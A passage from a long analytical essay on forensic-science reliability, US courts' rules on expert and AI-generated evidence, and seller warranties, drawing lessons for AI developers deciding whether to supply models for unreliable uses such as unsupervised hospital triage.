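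On 1 September 2005 the FBI made the suspension permanent. It said it "still firmly supports the scientific foundation" of the analysis but was stopping because of the cost of the equipment, the resources the tests required and questions about how much a match proved. It also said it had not determined past results to be wrong (Sniffen, 2005, *FBI Drops Controversial Bullet Tests*).

Inside the bureau, officials were more worried. In March 2005 Marc LeBeau, the head of the chemistry unit, applied one of the reviewers' statistical methods to 436 old cases and found that at least seven would now have a different result. The FBI tried another recommended method on a sample of 100 bullets, and most of the results changed. That summer the laboratory's director wrote to the head of the FBI, in a memo that Solomon obtained, "We cannot afford to be misleading to a jury." Yet the letters that the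 FBI sent that September described the effect on earlier reports as "unaddressed".

The official explanation later changed. In 2007 the FBI said it had stopped bullet lead analysis mainly because nobody could determine the significance of a match. LeBeau's 2013 conference summary, *Results of the FBI Laboratory's Evaluation of Compositional Bullet Lead Analysis Testimonies*, listed as reasons the lack of data on where bullets were sold, conflicts between the recommended statistical techniques, and the media's use of the label "junk science". According to the summary, the laboratory maintained that its earlier reports were not in error and that the method's foundation was valid.

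This denial was partly fair. The measurements were accurate, and the reviewers had left room for the method. But the laboratory had also been giving juries an inference from those measurements, and the reviewers found almost none of it justified. Dwight Adams, the laboratory director, ended the technique because he concluded that the testimony still permitted was too general to be of any value to jurors. The FBI gave it up without proof that its error rate was high.

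Citing cost was convenient because it didn't raise doubts about past cases. Within a year, the FBI gave a similar explanation when it stopped testing for gunshot residue, saying its resources were better spent on fighting terrorism. A study had recently found hundreds of residue-like particles in the FBI's own laboratory, according to a Baltimore Sun article that a blog reposted in 2012. Such contamination could cast doubt on where the residue in any sample had come from, but the FBI's stated reason gave readers no cause to question earlier tests.

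### The people already convicted

Stopping the tests did not help people already convicted. The FBI wrote to about 300 laboratories and agencies that had received positive results and asked them to pass the news to prosecutors. It also told the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and national associations of prosecutors and defence lawyers. It did not write to the defendants, who in many states had only two to four years to appeal based on new scientific evidence.

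A joint investigation by *The Washington Post* and *60 Minutes* then identified at least 250 cases in which prosecutors had used the analysis. In November 2007, two years after ending the tests, the FBI promised to review its examiners' testimony. LeBeau reported that the FBI eventually evaluated 232 transcripts and judged the testimony inappropriate in 150 of them (65%). Testimony was inappropriate if the examiner linked a bullet to one box of ammunition, otherwise overstated what a match meant, or failed to mention that many unrelated bullets would also match. The count therefore measures how often the FBI misled juries, but not how many of the convicted people were innocent.

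Only a few defendants went free. The Associated Press reported in early 2010 that at least three murder convictions had been overturned, in Colorado, Florida and Oregon. Two of the men had served at least 10 years, and the third had served 12. The Florida man had exhausted his appeals, but a letter from the FBI allowed him to reopen his case. The review left out defendants who had pleaded guilty, although some may have done so because they expected the bullet evidence to convict them.

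Others gained nothing. Lee Wayne Hunt, convicted of a double murder in North Carolina, failed to get a new trial even though the bullet match was the only forensic evidence and a lawyer had said that a co-defendant committed the murders alone. A New Jersey court reversed Michael Behn's conviction, but a second trial, based on other evidence, also ended in a conviction. In February 2026, more than 20 years after the FBI stopped the tests, Bowers (2026) drew attention in *Forensics* to a television report about a continuing push to review old convictions.

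An AI company that withdraws a model because it is unreliable would face the same problem if its customers had already used the model to deny people bail or benefits. The company may know which customers to warn, but only those customers know which people the decisions affected.

### Keeping a method but limiting its claims

The FBI kept using hair comparison after testing it against DNA. Examiners had long compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope. In 2002, FBI researchers used DNA to recheck hairs from old cases. Of 80 hairs that examiners had found indistinguishable from a known person's, 9 had come from somebody else.

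That is 11% of the matches. As with the customs model's flags, the share of matches that are wrong differs from the false positive rate because it also depends on how often the police had the right suspect.

The larger problem was what examiners told juries. After DNA exonerated three men whom FBI hair testimony had helped convict, the bureau agreed to review such testimony with the Justice Department, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) reports that at least 90% of the transcripts reviewed contained erroneous statements. Of the 268 trials in which the testimony counted against the defendant, 257 (96%) had errors. At least 33 of those defendants had been sentenced to death.

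These percentages count exaggerated statements, not mistaken matches, and an examiner could exaggerate even when the match was correct. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis here's how the FBI got it wrong* (2017) describes two of the main kinds of exaggeration. Some examiners implied that a hair could have come from only one person, and others gave a statistical probability for the match without any basis.

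The review concentrated on cases from before 2000, when the FBI began routinely testing hairs for mitochondrial DNA as well as examining them under the microscope. By 2015 the FBI said its examiners no longer made such statements. It offered free DNA tests when a court or prosecutor requested them, and the Justice Department promised not to use procedural rules such as time limits to block new claims in federal cases. But most of the testimony had been in state courts, where that promise did not apply. The review also did not cover state and local examiners, although the FBI had trained hundreds of them and its courses had included some of the same flawed language.

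PCAST proposed a technical limit for DNA mixtures. When several people have touched an object, their DNA profiles overlap, and many innocent people's profiles may fit somewhere in the mixture. The chance that a random person fits can be millions of times higher than with DNA from one person. PCAST found that examiners' own judgments about such complex mixtures were not reliable, but it accepted some computer programs for mixtures of DNA from three people in which the smallest contributor accounted for at least 20% of the intact DNA. It wanted more evidence before accepting the programs beyond those limits.

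A limit like this lets laboratories use a tool where tests support it and gives researchers a clear idea of what to test next. But it can be hard to apply, because examiners often can't tell with certainty how many people contributed to a mixture. A laboratory may therefore believe it is within the limit when it isn't. An AI developer that permitted only "routine" medical cases would have the same difficulty, since someone would first have to recognise which cases were routine.

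Bite-mark comparison has been the hardest method to keep out of use. In 2016 the Texas Forensic Science Commission, a state body that investigates complaints about forensic work, called for a moratorium on its use in criminal cases until research supported it, but the commission's advice did not bind the courts. Even after scientists clearly reject a method, it can take many years for a prisoner to benefit. Charles McCrory went to prison in Alabama in 1985 after an expert said a supposed bite mark on his murdered wife matched his teeth. A federal judge threw out the conviction on 21 September 2026, calling the method "grossly unreliable". Alabama asked the judge to reconsider the ruling, and McCrory was still in prison in late October (Segura and Smith, 2026, *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife's Murder*).

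Jimmie Duncan spent 27 years on death row in Louisiana in a case that also depended on bite marks. *He Was Convicted Based on Allegedly Fabricated Bite Mark Analysis* (Webster, 2025) reports that the dentist who examined the marks no longer thinks the method is reliable enough for court. A judge declared Duncan innocent in April 2025, but he was not released until seven months later (Balko, 2026, *The framing of Chris Duncan*). The state's supreme court upheld the ruling in June 2026, but Duncan still faced a possible retrial in September (Kissinger, 2026, *Jimmie Duncan Deserves His Life Back*). Better error studies alone would not have prevented this conviction, because a videotape shows the dentist pressing a mould of Duncan's teeth into the child's body.

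### Does experience count as evidence?

In 2016, the US Justice Department declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations on what courts should admit. In a rebuttal published in 2021, it argued that PCAST had been wrong to insist that only one kind of study could validate a method. The department had also described hair comparison as "valid and reliable" in draft guidance, relying on studies from the 1970s and 1980s. PCAST replied that later research had found substantial flaws in the main studies.

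Benjamin Kaminar, writing for an association of Texas prosecutors, points out that accredited laboratories have procedures for catching an individual analyst's mistakes, while the studies did not let a second examiner check the first one's work. Error rates in real cases should therefore be lower. If each examiner made a false match in 1 of 24 comparisons, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 1 of 576 comparisons.

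This is a good argument for testing the laboratory's whole procedure, but the 1 in 576 estimate is optimistic. A print that misleads one examiner may well mislead another, and a second examiner who knows the first one's answer may simply agree with it. After the FBI linked the wrong man to a terrorist bombing in Spain, an international committee concluded that the wish to confirm an existing suspicion had contributed to the mistake. Researchers would have to include verification in the test to learn how much it helps.

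Kaminar also objects that the studies measured the error rates of the examiners who took part, not of the method, and that PCAST overlooked a miscalculation in one fingerprint study. The first point is partly right, because different examiners or harder prints could produce different results. But a method that depends on judgment can't be tested apart from the people who use it. If the participants' results don't represent the profession, the remedy is to test more examiners.

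Casework seldom reveals the right answer, so the thousands of cases that many examiners would cite are weak evidence that their method works. An examiner who wrongly matches a bite mark may help to convict an innocent person, and the conviction then seems to confirm the match. An examiner can handle 10,000 cases this way without learning how many of their matches were wrong. Old cases become good evidence when someone can check them independently, as the FBI did when it retested the hairs with DNA.

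Experience may still make some examiners much better than the average examiner in a study. They can show this by taking a blind test, as PCAST asked. Some practitioners also warned that prosecutors would lose cases without bite-mark evidence. PCAST answered that the remedy would be to develop a valid method, and that the need for evidence did not make an invalid one acceptable.

### Who forced the limits?

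Outsiders were usually the ones who forced the change, even when the laboratory already had evidence of a problem.

| Method | Who applied the pressure | How long it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person | A New York court | A few years from the first use in court | Scientists developed reliable procedures |
| Fingerprints | National Research Council | More than a century from the first use | FBI and others measured error rates |
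| Bullet lead | A defendant's sister, two metallurgists, defence lawyers and the National Research Council | About 40 years from the first use, and 14 from the FBI's own 1991 study | FBI stopped the tests |
| Hair | Three exonerated men and their lawyers | 13 years from the FBI's own DNA study to the review's first results | FBI reviewed its old testimony and offered free DNA tests in affected cases |
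| Bite marks | Texas commission and PCAST | 31 years from McCrory's trial to their 2016 findings | Prosecutors were still defending a bite-mark conviction in 2026 |

The FBI had reasons to doubt its bullet matches in 1991 and its old hair matches in 2002, but it did not stop the bullet tests or review the hair testimony until people outside the bureau pressed the issue. In *Comparative Bullet Lead Analysis*, Giannelli (2010) treats the FBI's use and later defense of the bullet tests as a lesson in how forensic science sometimes works. Admitting that a method is unreliable invites challenges to a laboratory's earlier results, so laboratories have an incentive to delay the admission.

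When the FBI did stop testing bullet lead, the practice ended because nobody else offered the test. No single laboratory could have ended bite-mark comparison by refusing to do it, because a prosecutor could look for another dentist. Similarly, an AI developer can't end a use by refusing it if the customer can get a comparable model from a competitor.

DNA analysis improved fastest, perhaps because a court rejected it before laboratories had decades of convictions to defend. Many scientists outside forensic work also knew how to fix it, whereas bite-mark examiners had neither an early rejection nor that outside expertise.

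## How do courts keep out unreliable methods, and how well does it work?

A US judge can stop a jury from hearing about an unreliable method, as the New York court did when it excluded DNA evidence in 1989. Judges need this power because jurors often can't tell whether a confident expert is using a sound method. Over the past century, the main test has changed from whether specialists accept a method to whether the party offering it can show that it works.

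### From general acceptance to reliability

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man accused of murder wanted the jury to hear from a psychologist who had measured his blood pressure during questioning and concluded that he was telling the truth. The trial judge refused, and an appeal court in Washington, DC, agreed. It held that a scientific technique must have "gained general acceptance" in its field, and that the blood pressure test, a forerunner of the lie detector, had not.

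A judge who applies *Frye* only has to find out what specialists think of a method, not evaluate the science. But the answer depends on which specialists the judge consults. Dentists who compare bite marks tend to accept bite-mark comparison, so a judge who asks only them will admit it. The test can also keep out a sound method for years because the method is new. New York and California still use versions of the test.

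The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two boys had serious birth defects, and their families blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. No published study of patients had found that Bendectin caused birth defects. The families' experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and their own unpublished reanalysis of the earlier studies. The lower courts excluded this testimony because it had not gained general acceptance, but the Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer decisive. The trial judge had to decide whether the experts' reasoning was scientifically valid and relevant to the case. The Court suggested five things to consider:

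- whether scientists can test the method, and have done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people carry it out
- whether specialists generally accept it

A judge may give these factors different weights or use others, and the Court set no maximum error rate. When the appeals court reconsidered the case under the new test in 1995, it again excluded the families' experts.

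Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, reasonably doubted that judges should have to become "amateur scientists". *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges. Most supported the judge's role in screening experts, but only about 4% could clearly explain what an error rate was.

Two later cases completed the test. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals in the equipment he repaired. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with large doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude a conclusion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. It also held that an appeals court should overturn a trial judge's ruling on an expert only for an abuse of discretion, which is harder to show than an ordinary mistake. Two judges can therefore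 rule opposite ways on the same method, and both rulings may stand.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) began when a tyre blew out on a minivan and a passenger died in the crash. An engineer inspected the tyre by sight and touch, found too few signs of misuse and concluded that it must have been defective. The Supreme Court held that the reliability test applies to experts who rely on experience as well as to scientists, so it also covers fingerprint and firearms examiners. The Court accepted that inspecting a tyre this way might be reasonable in general. But it upheld the exclusion of the engineer's testimony because he had not shown that he could use the method to find the cause of this particular blowout, in an old tyre with worn tread and badly repaired punctures.

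### What the judge has to decide now

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as worded since 1 December 2023, the party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The last two requirements resemble PCAST's foundational validity and validity as applied.

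The Supreme Court had set this standard of proof in 1987, but the text of the rule did not include it. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, letting the expert testify and leaving the jury to decide how much to believe. The amendment makes clear that the judge must first decide whether the requirements are met.

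Under the "more likely than not" standard, a judge must be more than 50% sure that a method is reliable enough, but the rule doesn't define how reliable that is. Being right more than half the time isn't enough for a method to pass. The Ames Laboratory's firearms study, for example, found a false positive rate of 1 in 66, with an upper bound of 1 in 46. A judge who trusted the study and would tolerate a rate of 1 in 50 could find that the true rate was probably low enough, but a scientist who wanted 95% confidence could not, because the upper bound is above 1 in 50.

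### Do judges use the test?

Judges have seldom used the reliability requirement in Rule 702 to exclude the prosecution's evidence. In *The Myth of the Reliability Test*, Garrett and Fabricant (2018) collected 229 criminal cases from states that had adopted the rule's wording. In each case, the court quoted the reliability requirement and discussed it at least briefly. They report that the courts always admitted the evidence, largely by citing earlier rulings or the expert's qualifications, neither of which shows how often a method gives the wrong answer.

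The sample probably exaggerates the pattern, since written opinions in criminal cases come mostly from appeals by convicted defendants. If a trial judge excludes the prosecution's expert, the defendant has no reason to appeal that ruling, and it may never appear in a published opinion. Fabricant, who works for the Innocence Project, is also not a neutral observer. But other researchers have found much the same thing. *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony in State and Federal Criminal Cases* (Groscup et al., 2002) compared appeals from before and after 1993 and found little change in how often courts admitted experts. The National Research Council wrote in its 2009 review that the courts had been "utterly ineffective" in dealing with unproven forensic methods.

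Judges have been stricter with civil plaintiffs' experts than with prosecutors' experts. *Navigating Expert Reliability* (Risinger, 2000) examined rulings from the first years after *Daubert* and found that companies and other civil defendants usually won when they challenged a plaintiff's expert, while criminal defendants almost always lost when they challenged the prosecution's. Prosecutors usually won when they challenged a defence expert, so judges were not lenient toward all experts in criminal cases.

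This gap does not prove that judges treat identical evidence differently. A plaintiff's expert often has a new theory about what caused one illness, whereas a fingerprint examiner uses a method that courts have admitted for a century. But long use is a poor reason to admit a method that nobody has tested properly, and both experts are supposed to meet the same standard. One might even expect judges to be stricter when a mistake could put someone in prison.

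Money explains part of the difference. A drug company can pay several scientists to criticise a plaintiff's expert, while a court-appointed defence lawyer may struggle to pay for one. Precedent also favours the prosecution. Once a court has admitted a method, later judges can cite that ruling, and the method can build up a long record in court even if no judge ever examined a study of its errors.

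The 2023 amendment addresses some of this. Its official note advises judges to get an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible, and says examiners who rely on subjective judgment should avoid claiming certainty. But most criminal trials take place in state courts, and each state decides whether to copy the federal rule.

### Maryland limits what an examiner may say

Maryland adopted the *Daubert* test in 2020, and its highest court applied it to firearms comparison in *Abruquah v. State* (2023). A jury had convicted Kobina Abruquah of murder after an examiner testified that bullets from the scene came from his gun. The court held, four to three, that the trial judge should not have allowed this testimony without qualification. It found that the evidence supported an opinion that the marks on the bullets were consistent or inconsistent with the gun, but not an unqualified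 opinion that the gun had fired them. The court ordered a new trial.

Much of the dispute was about how to count inconclusive answers. Suppose examiners compare 100 pairs of bullets from different guns. They wrongly declare a match for 1 pair, correctly rule out 49 and call the other 50 inconclusive. The error rate is 1% if the inconclusive answers count as correct, 2% if researchers leave them out, and 51% if they count as mistakes. The last figure seems unfair, since an examiner who says "I can't tell" has not accused anyone. But a low rate can be misleading if examiners call hard pairs inconclusive more readily in a test than in a real case.

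The ruling resembles a developer's decision to permit a use but restrict what customers may conclude from the output. The court kept the part of the method that the evidence supported, and it did not have to call firearms comparison worthless to do so. The dissenting justices would have left the decision to the trial judge, who has wide discretion on such questions.

However, limiting how examiners word their testimony may not change what jurors conclude. In *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020) gave people versions of a trial that differed in how the examiner described a match. Hearing about a match made a guilty verdict more likely, and more cautious wording made little difference unless the examiner said only that the gun could not be excluded. Similarly, many customers will probably treat an AI system's result as decisive even if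 the developer tells them to treat it as "one factor among several."

### The attempt to write a rule for AI

Rule 702 was written for human witnesses, but software can now produce conclusions that used to require an expert. A party may present those conclusions through someone who can't explain them. Furman's example is a witness who presents face recognition results but merely "pressed the button". Rule 702 covers an AI system that an expert relies on, but it doesn't clearly cover this witness.

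Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

The Advisory Committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* records an eight-to-one vote in 2025 to seek public comment on it. The original version would have applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would have counted as expert testimony. It exempted basic scientific instruments.

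The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 was timely because parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule in its *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707*, arguing that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony.

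Opponents objected to the proposal for different reasons. The American Bar Association called it redundant because the existing rules already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). That is true when an expert presents the analysis, but the objection doesn't address a witness who only ran the software. Others saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

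The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) made nearly the opposite objection, that the proposed rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. The objection is serious because a rule that sets conditions for presenting AI output without an expert also permits lawyers to try it, and they may prefer evidence that nobody can cross-examine.

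A witness quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) objected to any borrowing from Rule 702, because judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit machines and algorithms. But under separate standards, Furman notes, the same AI output would be subject to one set of rules if an expert presented it and another if no expert did.

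### What the revised draft would require

The Committee rewrote the rule for its meeting on 7 May 2026. The new version would cover "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence and require a party to give notice before using such evidence. The four requirements remain, but the party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that found a low error rate. This largely answers the concern that the rule would encourage lawyers to do without experts.

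The draft's explanatory note would also have judges consider much of what the customs developer had to specify. They would examine whether the training data represented the population in the case, whether anyone had tested the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, whether people independent of the developer had evaluated it, and whether the other side could get access to it.

When nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result, the note advises the judge in most cases to find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party could still succeed if an expert described how the developer trained the system and validation studies showed a low error rate. The Committee was therefore willing to accept measured performance in place of an explanation, which is sensible if the test conditions resemble those of the case. Doctors likewise use some drugs because trials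 show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

The note expresses less confidence about what happens once the jury hears the evidence. Lawyers can't cross-examine a program about its assumptions as they can a human expert. The Committee suggests that judges warn jurors that machine output can be wrong and tell them not to assume it is reliable. If jurors treat this advice as they treated the cautious wording about guns, it will not help much.

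### Why the rule stalled

The Committee decided to have technology experts and others examine the revised draft in the autumn, partly to find out whether a rule was necessary, rather than send it out for comment. When the Standing Committee, which oversees the federal rules, met on 3 and 4 June, Rule 707 was on its agenda only for information, with no recommendation to approve it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

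The Committee scheduled its symposium for 15 October 2026. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the symposium was meant to decide whether the drafts were needed and, if so, how to make them workable. The symposium's outcome is less clear than the decision in May. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, which was online by early November, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. It lists worries about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The rule seems close to abandonment, though the Committee has apparently not formally dropped it.

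Bellin would close the gap with the rule against hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Furman reports that the current rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because its remedy is to cross-examine the original speaker and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin's proposal would avoid this problem by changing the definition of hearsay to include AI output, and the rule's existing exceptions would help judges decide which output to admit. But those exceptions mostly depend on the circumstances in which someone made a statement, so judges would still need error rates to know whether a system is good at the task.

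For now, judges must apply general rules to AI output that is offered without an expert. One of them, Rule 901, requires evidence that a process "produces an accurate result", but the standard of proof is lower than under Rule 702.

### How far a developer's refusal resembles a judge's ruling

Rule 702 requires the party that wants to use a method to show that it works. A developer could similarly refuse an untested use until the customer produced evidence that the model was reliable enough for it. But a party in court usually chooses its own expert and can ask for the underlying data, while the customer may have no access to the model except through the developer. A developer that puts the burden of proof on customers should give them, or an independent laboratory, enough access to test the model.

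The level of proof is a separate choice. It takes 3,000 error-free trials to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the customer only had to show that this was more likely than not, about 700 would be enough, assuming that all error rates seemed equally likely before the test. That standard may be adequate for a civil lawsuit over money, but a developer could reasonably ask for more if mistakes would kill people.

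The Committee has considered a different way to divide the burden for deepfakes (fake recordings or images made with AI). Under its draft Rule 901(c), a party that calls a video fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it did, the other side would have to show that the video was more likely than not genuine. According to the draft's explanatory note, a bare claim of fakery should not put the court and the other side to the time and expense of an inquiry. In May the Committee kept the draft in reserve because few courts had yet dealt with deepfakes. Only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

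This two-step approach would suit a developer's objection to a use in which its system already has a good record. The developer would have to produce some failures before the customer had to respond, and a few hundred test cases would often be enough. A new and dangerous use has no such record, so the ordinary burden under Rule 702 makes more sense.

The courts' focus on the specific task also works well for AI. After *Kumho Tire*, an expert can't defend a conclusion by showing that the method works for something else. Likewise, a customer can't use a model's high mathematics scores to prove that it is fit to choose which passengers to search.

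AI developers can also demand error rates, as courts do, but the demand is easy to ignore. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told judges to consider a method's error rate but not what to do when nobody had measured it, and many judges admitted the evidence anyway. A developer can avoid this problem by stating in advance that it will refuse a use if there is no suitable test.

Unlike a developer that assesses its own model, a judge has no financial interest in the method, hears both sides and usually has to give reasons that a higher court can review. The developer is both a party to the dispute and its judge. It loses money when it refuses a sale, which makes the refusal more believable, but it may also want to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity. It could also set an impossible standard for a use that it dislikes for other reasons. An outside evaluator could reduce this problem, especially if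 both sides had agreed on the standard before the test. But neutrality is not enough, since neutral judges accepted weak forensic evidence for decades.

A judge who excludes a lie detector test controls only what the jury hears, and detectives may still use the machine to decide whom to question. A developer that refuses a sale can prevent uses that would never come before a court. But its refusal is easier to get around, because the customer can often buy a similar model from a competitor, while a lawyer can't take excluded evidence to a different judge in the middle of a trial.

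When a judge excludes a method, the trial continues with the other evidence, and the prosecution still has to prove its case. But a customer that can't buy a model still has to make the same decisions without it. If customs officers already search twice as many innocent passengers as the model would, refusing to supply it could leave more people worse off, even though the model fails the developer's standard. So a developer should find out how well the customer does the job now before deciding what error rate to tolerate.

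## What does a seller owe a buyer whose purpose the product cannot serve?

Judges test a method's reliability only when someone brings its results to court. A product's unreliability is more often a matter between buyer and seller. Customers who tell a seller what they need a product for and follow the seller's advice can often sue if the product can't do the job.

In the United States, this right comes from section 2-315 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law whose rules on sales every state except Louisiana has adopted. Under it, a seller makes an implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose, an unwritten promise that becomes part of the sale. The promise arises if the seller has reason to know the buyer's purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgment to choose suitable goods. The seller can exclude it with a valid disclaimer.

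According to the official comments printed with the D.C. Code's *§ 28:2-315*, the District's version of the section, the buyer has to prove only that the circumstances should have made the purpose clear to the seller, not that the seller knew it. But the buyer must actually have relied on the seller, so a buyer who insists on a particular brand gets no warranty of fitness.

Under section 2-314, merchants who regularly sell a kind of product also make a warranty of merchantability, promising that the product is fit for its ordinary purposes. The D.C. Code comments use shoes to show how this differs from the warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. People generally use shoes for walking on ordinary ground, but a seller may know that a customer has chosen a pair for climbing mountains. A seller who recommends good walking shoes to a climber may break the warranty of fitness even though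 the shoes are merchantable.

A developer that calls its model unreliable for one task makes the same distinction, since the model may be excellent at everything else. A seller can breach either warranty without being careless. A seller who honestly and reasonably believed that the shoes would suit a climber is still liable if they don't.

Section 2-316 sets the rules for disclaimers. A seller can exclude the fitness warranty only in conspicuous writing. To exclude the merchantability warranty, the seller normally has to use the word "merchantability". Selling a product "as is" usually excludes both. Buyers also lose the implied warranties for defects they should have noticed when they examined the product, or would have noticed had they not refused to examine it.

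### Is an AI model a product or a service?

These warranties cover only goods, which the Code defines as things that are movable when the parties identify them to the contract. A computer program is hard to classify. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated software as goods, comparing a program on a disk to an orchestra's performance on a compact disc, which is movable even though the performance itself is not. Courts have been less willing to apply the Code when a customer mainly pays for a programmer's labour. If a contract mixes goods and services, they usually ask which predominates.

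The comparison is weaker still for a hosted AI model, because the customer never receives a copy. A hospital, for example, sends a patient's details to the developer's computers and gets an answer back. Because they exchange only information and the developer can change the model overnight, the arrangement looks like a service. Suppliers of services generally promise only to take reasonable care, which is easier to do than to guarantee that the result will be fit for its purpose.

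On the other hand, thousands of customers may use the same standard model, and none of them can look inside it. They depend on the seller's judgment at least as much as someone buying shoes does. It would be odd if a hospital had a warranty only when the model ran on its own computers and not when it ran in a data centre. A judge persuaded by this could apply the Code's rules by analogy, but a developer can't predict whether one would.

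The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model rules, tried to avoid the problem in its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* (2009). Under these principles, a company that supplies software for money promises that the software has no serious hidden defects that the company knows about, and no disclaimer can remove that promise. The principles don't bind any court, but under them a developer's test results would matter whether or not software counts as goods, since the developer would have to disclose a serious failure or risk liability for hiding it.

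Product liability law has its own definition of a product, and it lets injured people sue even if they bought nothing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims over her son's death proceed. The judge treated a chatbot app as a product where the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether the app was defective.

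### A hospital asks for unsupervised triage

Suppose a hospital asks a vendor for a model that will decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, with no nurse checking its choices. In the vendor's tests, the model missed 20 of 200 urgent cases (10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%). If the hospital treats 2,000 urgent patients a year, the model would probably miss between 130 and 300 of them. This example assumes that a court would apply the Code.

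Unsupervised triage is clearly a particular purpose if the vendor sells a general model that most customers use to write letters and summarise records. If the vendor markets a "triage model", triage becomes its ordinary purpose and the warranty of merchantability matters too. Merchantable goods need only be of average quality, so the model might meet that warranty if competing products miss just as many patients, but it could still be unfit for use without a nurse.

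The vendor has reason to know the purpose because the hospital stated it. Less direct evidence could be enough. If the hospital had asked only for a triage tool, but then asked the vendor's engineers to remove the screen on which a nurse approves each decision, the vendor should have realised that the hospital planned to use the tool without a nurse's approval.

Reliance is easier to dispute. A small hospital that asks which model to buy, and has nobody who can test one, is relying on the vendor. A large hospital might run the model on its own patients for six months without acting on the results, compare it with three others and order it by name. That hospital has used its own judgment, and the same may be true of a hospital that writes the technical specifications. Under the D.C. Code comments, the warranty of fitness normally takes priority over conflicting warranties, but not when the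 buyer supplied the specifications.

The hospital must also show that the model was unfit, and missing one patient in ten does not by itself prove this. If the hospital's nurses miss one in seven, the vendor could argue that the model is good enough. The hospital could reply that nurses notice when a waiting patient gets worse, while the model assesses each patient only once. A court would have to decide how well an unsupervised triage system needs to perform, which would be much easier if the parties had agreed on a tolerable miss rate before the sale.

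If the hospital wins, it can recover the difference between what the model was worth and what it would have been worth had it been fit for the hospital's purpose. It may also recover consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from the failure, such as compensation it had to pay to patients. Business contracts often exclude consequential damages, and courts usually enforce the exclusion.

### Silence, disclaimer, warning or refusal

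The vendor has four main choices once it has the test results.

| Vendor's choice | Hospital's warranty claim | Injured patient's claim against the vendor | Likely use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Strong if the hospital relied on the vendor | Strong | Unsupervised |
| Sells "as is" | Weak | Mostly unaffected by the disclaimer | Unsupervised |
| Discloses the results and sells | Weak if the results were accurate | Possible, but the hospital shares more of the blame | Perhaps with a nurse checking |
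| Refuses | None | None | The hospital uses something else |

Silence is the riskiest choice because the vendor's own records would show that it knew the model couldn't serve the hospital's purpose. If its salespeople also called the model safe for emergencies, the hospital could allege fraud, and a disclaimer of implied warranties offers little protection against that claim. A brochure promising that the model catches 99% of emergencies would create an express warranty, which the vendor can't disclaim in the small print.

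A vendor that sells a system "as is" moves most of the financial risk to the hospital without telling it how large the risk is. The hospital might readily accept the "as is" clause because such clauses are standard in software contracts. Its patients never agreed to the contract, so the clause generally doesn't prevent them from suing the vendor for negligence or a defective product.

Disclosing the results helps the hospital more. The hospital can then put a nurse back in the process, use the model only for less urgent patients, or look for another product. If it goes ahead anyway, it will struggle to show that it relied on the vendor's judgment, because the vendor judged the model unsuitable.

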